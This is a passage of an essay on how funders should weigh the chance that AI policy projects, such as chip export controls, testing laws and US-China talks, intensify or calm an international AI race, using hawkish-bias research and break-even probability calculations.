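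CSET has received far more money than dialogue projects, but that doesn't show whether anyone left a calmer race out of the calculation. Founders Pledge puts total philanthropic funding for backchannel diplomacy involving the United States at only $1 million to $4 million a year, while the first CSET grant alone averaged $11 million a year. Open Philanthropy also recommended $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on preventing miscalculation with military AI, less than a five-hundredth of what it gave CSET. But a working group costs far less than a think tank, and funders may have found few good dialogues to support.

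On this evidence, evaluators often draw the line unevenly, but not consistently in the hawks' favour. The sample is small and comes mostly from people who already worry about AI races. Funders with closer ties to defence might do worse.

### Are people biased towards hawks anyway?

Funders and officials might also lean towards hawks for psychological reasons. In a 2007 article in *Foreign Policy*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed the biases that 40 years of research had uncovered, and said they were startled to find that all of them favoured hawks (quoted in Opinio Juris, *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win*, 2007). They argued that when a leader hears from a hawk and a dove, these biases make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be.

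*Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon 2009) discusses seven such biases, two of which concern what a funder leaves out by ignoring the rival's reaction. In a classic experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. They judged the writers by their essays even when they knew the writers had not chosen which side to argue. We similarly tend to attribute a rival's hostility to its character and overlook the pressure it is under, including pressure from us.

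We also overestimate how obvious our own intentions are. When American forces advanced towards the Yalu River during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson was sure the Chinese knew the advance was no threat to them, but China sent almost 800,000 troops. A milder case comes from Samm Sacks, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that one Chinese participant pointed out that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

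A third bias, *pseudo-certainty*, resembles the funder's rule even more closely. In one experiment, people were offered a game with a 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage, where they would get either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45. They had to choose before the game started, and 74 percent chose the sure $30. When the experimenters described the same odds in one step, as a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $45, 58 percent preferred the $45. In the two-stage version, people had treated the $30 as certain even though they might never reach the second stage.

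Kahneman and Renshon apply this to the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel captured from Egypt in 1967. Israeli hawks didn't want to give it back because it would be extremely valuable in another war. That was true, but returning it could also make another war less likely. To illustrate with my own percentages, suppose keeping the Sinai cut Israel's chance of losing a war, if one happened, from 40 to 20 percent, but raised the chance of war from 10 to 30 percent. The overall chance of Israel fighting and losing a war would then be 6 percent with the Sinai and 4 percent without it. Israel returned it, and the two countries have been at peace for decades.

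A funder makes the same mistake on purpose if they ask how useful a lead would be in a fierce race but not whether getting the lead would make the race fiercer.

Other biases work against agreements. People who had just received a coffee mug wanted about $7 to part with it, while people without one valued it at about $3.50. If states feel the same way about weapons, a treaty that cuts two rivals' arsenals by a tenth will seem unfair to both. People also think less of a proposal when it comes from an opponent. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they were told Palestinians had written it. Both biases could work against a verification scheme, since each side would have to open its data centres under rules the other side helped write.

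Matthew Continetti, a conservative journalist, soon replied to the article that doves have the same biases. In Opinio Juris's summary of his reply, doves take a rival's docility at face value, just as hawks do its hostility. Continetti also complained, in a passage that The American Conservative quotes, that an account of when hawks win has to include power, ideology and interest, and that the authors seemed biased themselves. The liberal journalist Matthew Yglesias broadly agreed with the article, noting that most decisions to go to war have been mistakes for at least one side.

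Continetti's first point seems right but incomplete. A dove who trusts a friendly gesture too readily misjudges character in much the same way. But Kahneman and Renshon have evidence that once people distrust a rival, they explain its good behaviour by circumstances and its bad behaviour by its nature. This bias favours hawks in a rivalry as well established as the one between America and China.

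The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Disagreement Case Study* that biases may exist because they are useful, as when a salesperson sells more by sincerely believing in a poor product. Nations might likewise do better if they are somewhat too confident and suspicious, and they might not be suspicious *enough*. Until we know which way we err, we can't say that hawks are too persuasive. Kahneman and Renshon answered that even if evolution had given small bands of prehistoric humans the right amount of aggression, it would be surprising if that amount were still right in an age of nuclear weapons.

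That answer works against the claim that our biases are ideal, but Hanson hadn't claimed that. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that hawkish bias is more useful than mistaken, and he assigned half of that to the possibility that it helps the individual hawk and not the group. So even he thought it only about 25 percent likely that the bias mostly benefits the country.

Kahneman and Renshon call their claim a chance observation with no deep explanation, and say that nobody can prove a bias caused any particular decision. Most of the experiments had nothing to do with international conflict. Kahneman and Renshon also mention Europe in the 1930s, when more leaders should have blamed Hitler's character rather than the Treaty of Versailles.

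Still, a committee might not correct these biases. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, 2022) found in three large experiments that groups were as prone to several of them as individuals, and that more diverse groups did no better. The experiments didn't test grant committees, but I see no strong reason to expect them to be immune.

Whether a funder who can't trust their own judgement of the rival should leave the reaction out depends on how bad that judgement is. If the reaction will do 12 points of harm and a biased funder estimates 5, leaving it out increases the funder's error from 7 points to 12. Leaving it out helps only if the bias is strong enough to reverse the sign, so that the funder expects the rival to back down when it will in fact speed up.

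### The hawk's answer

A hawk could reply that a fair method must also count the benefits of strength. Deterrence works through the rival's reaction. For example, a state that expects its secret AI project to fail for lack of chips may never start it. A funder who leaves out all reactions leaves out this benefit as well as the retaliation.

In the first example, enforcement had 10 points of direct benefit and provoked 12 points of harm. If it also deters a secret project that would have done 14 points of harm, it is worth 12 points instead of minus 2. Counting all the effects can therefore favour a hawkish project.

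Many people who worry about AI catastrophes accept some version of this. The Center for AI Safety bases its advice to the US government on nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness, and recommends strict chip controls with technology to verify the chips' locations. Marsh gives two reasons to want a stronger American position: the United States seems more likely to use advanced AI wisely, and a bigger lead would let it spend more of its resources on safety without falling behind.

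A hawk can add that restraint also provokes reactions. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons, Soviet leaders apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, who worked in the Soviet programme and later defected, wrote that they saw continuing defensive research at an American base as a sign of a hidden offensive programme. The Soviet Union went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge tells this story to show that more contact between experts might have helped, while a hawk might say it shows the danger of disarming first. Either way, it supports verification better than unilateral gestures.

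I think the hawk is right that deterrence and lead time belong in the calculation. Whether they outweigh the downsides depends a lot on how likely an agreement is. Suppose enforcement is worth 10 points if the United States and China were never going to reach a deal, and minus 20 if it spoils one they would otherwise have made. A hawk who puts the chance of spoiling a deal at 10 percent should value enforcement at plus 7, while someone who puts it at 40 percent should value it at minus 2. The two could therefore disagree about whether to fund enforcement even if they agreed about everything else.

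Enforcement might also help bring about a deal. Marsh argues that a state that expects to lose a race has more reason to negotiate, so a bigger American lead could make a reluctant China more willing to talk. But a bigger lead could also make the United States less willing. If both sides are already close to wanting an agreement, the second effect may matter more.

### When the bias is systematic

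Leaving out race effects overrates a project if its expected race effect is harmful and underrates it if the effect is beneficial, in either case by the size of the effect. When a funder is choosing between two projects, only the difference between their race effects matters. If enforcement has an expected race effect of minus 12 and verification has one of plus 15, enforcement gets an undeserved advantage of 27 points. If both have an expected race effect of minus 12, the funder overrates both equally and still ranks them correctly. If both effects are zero, as they would be if the cancellation argument were right, leaving them out introduces no bias.

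Funders therefore systematically favour hawkish projects when they count denied chips or protected leads as direct benefits but leave out race effects that are worse, on average, for hawkish projects than for de-escalating ones. Making more grants won't fix this bias, because the errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel out.

The evidence on actual projects supports a fairly mild version of this claim. Even odds of calming the race seemed reasonable for export controls, and a 60 to 65 percent chance for talks. If either could raise or lower the risk by 30 points, the expected race effect is zero for the controls and a reduction of 6 to 9 points for the talks. Leaving out race effects would then give the controls an undeserved advantage of 6 to 9 points, entirely because it underrates the talks. The advantage would be much smaller if the governments were going to hold the talks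 anyway.

Some funders won't accept odds that precise. They may say only that the race effect of enforcement is between minus 30 and plus 10, and that of verification between minus 10 and plus 30. Leaving out race effects could then favour enforcement by as much as 60 points or verification by as much as 20, so these funders can't conclude either that the method is biased towards hawkish projects or that it is neutral.

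## Ways to judge a project without dropping its race effects

A funder who can't give exact odds may still be able to decide about a single project. They only need to know whether its chance of making the race worse is above or below a threshold that we can calculate with simple algebra.

### The break-even probability

Let D be the direct benefit, and suppose the race effect is either a harm or a gain of R points. The project is worth D − R if it intensifies the race and D + R if it eases it. If p is the probability that it intensifies the race, its expected value is

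p(D − R) + (1 − p)(D + R) = D + R(1 − 2p).

This is above zero if p is below (1 + D/R)/2. The race term disappears only at exactly even odds, the special case that the cancellation argument assumes. The direct benefit allows for worse odds, but p must stay less than D/(2R) above one half, and that margin shrinks as the race effect grows. Here are the figures for the briefing campaign, which has a direct benefit of 10 points.

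| Race effect (R) | Break-even probability of harm | Points lost if p rises by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None: worth doing even if harm is certain | 0.1 |
| 30 | 66.7% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 55% | 2 |
| 500 | 51% | 10 |

If R is smaller than D, a funder can ignore the race effect and still be right that the project beats doing nothing. But if R is 500, misjudging p by one percentage point changes the project's estimated value by as much as the direct benefit.

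Showing that a project is better than doing nothing isn't always enough, because the money might fund something better. Suppose it could otherwise pay for the scheme that trains AI testers, worth 8 points. The campaign is then only 2 points better before we count the race effect, and the break-even probability for an R of 30 falls from 66.7 to 53.3 percent. Even if R is only 5, which is too small to make the campaign harmful, the scheme is the better choice once p passes 70 percent.

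The formula also assumes that the possible harm and gain are the same size, but they may differ if risk is nonlinear. For a harm of H and a gain of G, the break-even probability is (D + G)/(H + G).

### Which side of the line?

The simplest procedure is to report the break-even probability and ask whether p is clearly above or below it. For example, our rough guess from the evidence about real projects was that a campaign that leads with national security is about 60 percent likely to make the race worse. That is acceptable if R is 30, but if R is 100, the campaign does 10 points of net harm. So the funder has to consider the size of the race effect as well as its direction.

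A light testing law and talks with China both seemed more likely to calm the race than to intensify it. Any such project passes, whatever the size of R, as long as the possible harm and gain are equal. For export controls, the odds seemed even and the effect could be hundreds of points, so the answer depends on whether p is 50 or 52 percent, and nobody can estimate p that precisely.

The procedure can also work for someone whose beliefs are too vague to give p a single value. If p could reasonably be anything from 40 to 70 percent, the funder can't tell whether the campaign is better than doing nothing when R is 30. But if R is below 25, the campaign is better across the whole range.

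The projects with the largest race effects need the most precise estimates. Even a funder who knew which way each past campaign had pushed the race would need a record of about (2R/D)² similar campaigns to distinguish even odds from the break-even probability by two standard errors. With D at 10, that is 36 campaigns if R is 30, 400 if R is 100, and 10,000 if R is 500, and nobody has a record of even 36.

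This is a serious problem, but calculating the break-even probability at least reveals it. A funder who sets the race effect to zero would not notice that the decision depends on one percentage point. The calculation can also save work. When R is 500, doubling the direct benefit moves the break-even probability only from 51 to 52 percent, so estimating that benefit more carefully is of little use.

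### Greaves's suggestion

A funder could set aside borderline projects and look for a clearer one. In a talk to students, Greaves (2020) discussed several responses to cluelessness. One was to ignore whatever we can't estimate, which she found tempting but wrong, like looking only under the lamppost. Her favourite was to choose projects designed to improve the far future. If the distant effects of bednets matter most and we can't tell whether they are good, we might do better with projects where we "more robustly have at least some clue." Her examples were reducing the risk of human extinction and improving long-lasting political institutions.

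A funder could adapt Greaves's idea, which wasn't about AI races, in two ways. The cautious way is to choose projects whose direct benefit outweighs any plausible race effect. The other, which is closer to her reasoning, is to admit that the race matters most and fund something meant to calm it, such as verification.

Projects for the cautious version are surprisingly hard to find. *Quotes*, DiGiovanni's collection of recent warnings about backfire in AI safety, includes Wei Dai's argument that company leaders and officials are unlikely to release a system while problems they can easily understand remain unsolved. Solving those problems may therefore bring the release forward and leave less time for the ones they don't understand. A testing law that catches only the obvious flaws could have the same effect.

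Protecting AI systems from sabotage, which also sounds safe, could encourage racing. In 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *#226*, host Rob Wiblin raised the possibility with Karnofsky that states may be less eager to race if they fear that a rival has secretly tampered with their systems, so better protection could remove a reason for restraint. Karnofsky answered that frightened states might equally well take the risk and race anyway.

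It makes more sense to multiply the size of a possible race effect by its probability than to exclude every project for which someone can tell a story like this, which would leave no projects. Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of affecting the race, and would do 500 points of harm or good if it did. Its R is 5, so a direct benefit of 10 outweighs it.

Aiming at the race itself has a different drawback. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that Greaves's advice doesn't reliably reduce complex cluelessness and sometimes makes it worse, because serious attempts to shape the distant future are inherently hard to predict and prone to backfire. A reader of Greaves's talk similarly compared such projects to PlayPumps, children's roundabouts meant to pump water for African villages, which turned out to be worse than the hand pumps they replaced. People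 could at least check how well the PlayPumps worked, which is harder to do for a project meant to shape the distant future.

Friederich distinguishes causes that work under many conditions from causes that depend on countless details. A light switch works whatever the weather, while helping someone across a road leads to a particular child's birth only if many other things happen too. A project with a dependable influence on the race isn't necessarily a better bet, because we may not know whether that influence is good or bad. Friederich describes a traveller, Alice, who is hurrying to catch a boat and comes to a fork in the road with no signpost. Her choice will certainly determine whether she catches the boat, but she doesn't know which road to take.

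A funder who pays for verification may be in Alice's position, since the project's direct benefit is only 1 point. If R is 30, the project breaks even at a 51.7 percent chance that its race effect is harmful, so its expected value depends almost entirely on the sign of that effect. Greaves's suggestion is therefore useful only when there is some evidence about the sign, as there is for talks.

### Redesigning and pairing projects

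Sometimes the funder can change the project. Suppose the campaigners stop describing AI as a national-security matter and argue for the testing law as consumer protection. The new argument is a little less persuasive, so the direct benefit falls from 10 points to 9, but the race effect shrinks from 30 points to 8. The campaign is then worth between 1 and 17 points, so it does some good whichever way it pushes the race.

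A funder who believed the cancellation argument would refuse this change, because it lowers the expected value from 10 points to 9. But the new version is better if p exceeds about 52.3 percent, so giving up one point seems well worth it for anyone who isn't sure the odds are even.

When a funder can't take the risky part out of a project, it may be able to add something that offsets it. St Jules (2020) points out in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* that a set of projects can look good on every view we find plausible even if each project looks harmful on some of those views. Suppose the campaigners keep the security message but add a proposal for talks with the rival. The table shows what each part might be worth, depending on what moves the officials.

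| | Officials mostly want to win | Officials mostly fear an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Security campaign | −20 | +40 |
| Proposal for talks | +25 | −5 |
| Both | +5 | +35 |

The proposal does slight harm when officials fear an accident, because they would have opened talks anyway and an outside plan hinders the talks. Each part is harmful in one column, but together they are good in both.

This hedge works because the proposal does the most good in the situation where the campaign does harm. Adding a peaceful project to a hawkish one isn't enough on its own. If the two effects were unrelated, the worst case for the pair would be minus 25 points, which is worse than the campaign alone.

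Karnofsky suggests a similar combination for China in the 80,000 Hours interview. He hopes the United States will keep its lead and use it to offer a deal under which nobody races. He thinks this might go better than negotiating when the two countries are close and either could win by breaking the deal. He has also wondered whether to say openly that the aim is to get through the arrival of advanced AI without big changes in the balance of power, since rivals might find that easier to accept.

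However, officials may accept only one half of the pair. They may welcome the message that their country must stay ahead and ignore the proposal for talks, much as the friend in Karnofsky's older story heard that AI was powerful and missed that it was dangerous. In the left-hand column, where officials mostly want to win, the pair is worth minus 20 points plus 25 times the chance that they take up the proposal. That chance would have to be at least 80 percent for the pair to break even, which seems optimistic unless the campaigners can write the talks into the same law as the tests.

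A companion project can also have its own side effects. The reader who mentioned PlayPumps proposed pairing bednets with family planning to offset the bednets' effect on population, but didn't know what to add for the effects on the economy. Two projects that offset each other's race effects are worth funding only if enough direct benefit remains. Greaves imagines one donor paying to increase the population and another paying to reduce it. They would do better to talk to each other and fund something else they both think is good.

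### Waiting for evidence

A funder who can't decide could pay for research first. Suppose R is 30 and the odds are even, so funding the campaign now is worth 10 points. If a study could show for certain whether the campaign eases or worsens the race, the funder would go ahead only if it eases the race. There is a 50% chance of that, and the campaign would then be worth 40 points, so the average is 20. The study therefore adds 10 points, as much as funding the campaign now.

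Real studies are less accurate. Suppose one gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. After a reassuring result the campaign is worth 22 points, and after a worrying one it is worth minus 2, so the funder drops it. The average is 11 points, only one more than without the study. If the study is right 60 percent of the time, the campaign is still worth 4 points after a worrying result. The funder would then go ahead whatever the study found, so the study adds nothing.

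A larger race effect makes evidence more valuable and lowers the accuracy a study needs to be useful. If R is 100, the same 60 percent study raises the average from 10 points to 15, because a worrying result now changes the decision.

The funder has to weigh this against the losses from delay. If waiting a year reduces the direct benefit by 2 points, the 70 percent study no longer produces a net gain when R is 30. Waiting also affects the race, because somebody else, perhaps a company that wants subsidies, may brief the officials in the meantime. The research itself could do harm if it involves asking officials how they would respond to a rival's AI programme, since some of them may not have thought of AI as a contest before.

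Karnofsky's argument for staying in the AI industry relies on a similar point about abstaining. He thinks that if Anthropic, where he works, slowed down, its competitors would be delighted, and the main effect would be to take its staff out of the race. He thinks development would slow a little, which he would welcome, but that the overall result would be bad. His wife co-founded Anthropic and he has a large financial stake in it, so we should be cautious about his conclusion, but he is surely right that not acting has consequences too.

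Karnofsky also distrusts the idea of keeping options open in policy, and concludes that giving a government an option isn't neutral. A funder who leaves money in the bank can decide later how to spend it, but a funder who campaigns for a new government power in case someone needs it one day can't choose who will be in office then.

DiGiovanni objects more generally that building up our ability to act on considerations we haven't thought of yet doesn't solve the problem if the unintended effects may well outweigh the benefit of being better prepared. This objection is hard to answer if we care about everything that will ever happen. For our funder's narrower question, whether the effects outweigh the benefit depends on the study. Showing each of 100 retired officials one of two versions of a briefing, and asking what policies they would support, might teach us a good deal and would hardly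 alarm a rival. A year-long public inquiry into whether the country is losing the AI race would be more likely to alarm one.

### Barely better than even

A funder may still have odds very close to even after all these procedures. Karnofsky thinks this is normal for AI safety work and that people should do the work anyway. In a July 2025 interview, Wiblin asked him whether someone with a well-defined project could be 60 percent confident that it would do good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky said "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49", meaning closer to even. He expected that the more we learn, the more the chance of doing good will look like "50+ε%", or barely above one half.

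One of his reasons applies especially to governance. Almost any policy centralises or decentralises power, and either could be disastrous. *Quotes* includes a related remark by the policy researcher Helen Toner that a race with only two leading companies may be easier to calm than one with ten, but could leave an incredibly powerful technology in very few hands. Our funder's points count only the chance of a catastrophe, so they may leave out some of the harms of a calmer race.

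Karnofsky's odds shouldn't be put straight into the break-even formula, because they describe whether a project does good overall across billions of years, not whether it calms a race. He agreed that 60 to 40 is more reasonable for people with narrower aims. He also agreed that doing much more of *everything* in AI safety would have better odds than 51 to 49, because the errors of many projects partly offset one another. But if each project has a 51 percent chance of doing good and a 49 percent chance of doing equal harm, 100 projects together have only about a 58 percent chance of doing good overall, and reaching 98 percent takes about 10,000. This calculation also assumes that the projects are independent, and projects that share a framing aren't.

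Karnofsky argues for acting because these are odds of 51 to 49 "on maybe the most important thing that will ever happen to humanity." If a project will do either 500 points of good or 500 points of harm, a 51 percent chance of good makes it worth 10 points in expectation, the same as our campaign's direct benefit. But if the harm would be more than about 4 percent larger than the good, the project has a negative expected value. Karnofsky says the uncertainty about sign is a big part of why he doesn't rate AI work as orders of magnitude better than other causes, and he suggests that people who want a small but dependable impact work on global poverty or farm animal welfare.

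DiGiovanni draws a different lesson from the same interview. In *Quotes* he reproduces many of Karnofsky's examples of how safety work can backfire, and doubts that we can weigh them against the benefits precisely enough to judge a project good or bad in expectation "without making an arbitrary call." He doesn't quote the odds, but his objection applies to them too. If the chance of doing good could reasonably be anything from 45 to 55 percent, the project's expected value is anywhere from minus 50 to plus 50 points, and choosing 51 percent from that range would be arbitrary.

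Karnofsky's account seems to support this. He says that whenever he returns to a project, he has new thoughts about whether it is good or bad. If new considerations keep moving the odds towards even, it isn't clear why the odds should end up just above even instead of just below. Wiblin suggested that they might end up above because people have some ability to tell what is beneficial. That is plausible, and people who try to achieve something usually do better than people who don't. But it is a weak basis for a margin of one percentage point, especially when people tend to fund the projects whose benefits they have overestimated.

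DiGiovanni seems right that nobody can defend odds of 51 to 49 on the whole future, but our funder often doesn't need odds that precise. Suppose the campaign has a direct benefit of 10 points and between a 40 and a 60 percent chance of making the race worse. If its race effect is 30 points in either direction, the campaign is worth between 4 and 16 points, and the funder can go ahead without a more precise estimate. If its race effect is 500 points, the campaign is worth between minus 90 and plus 110, and the direct benefit hardly matters.
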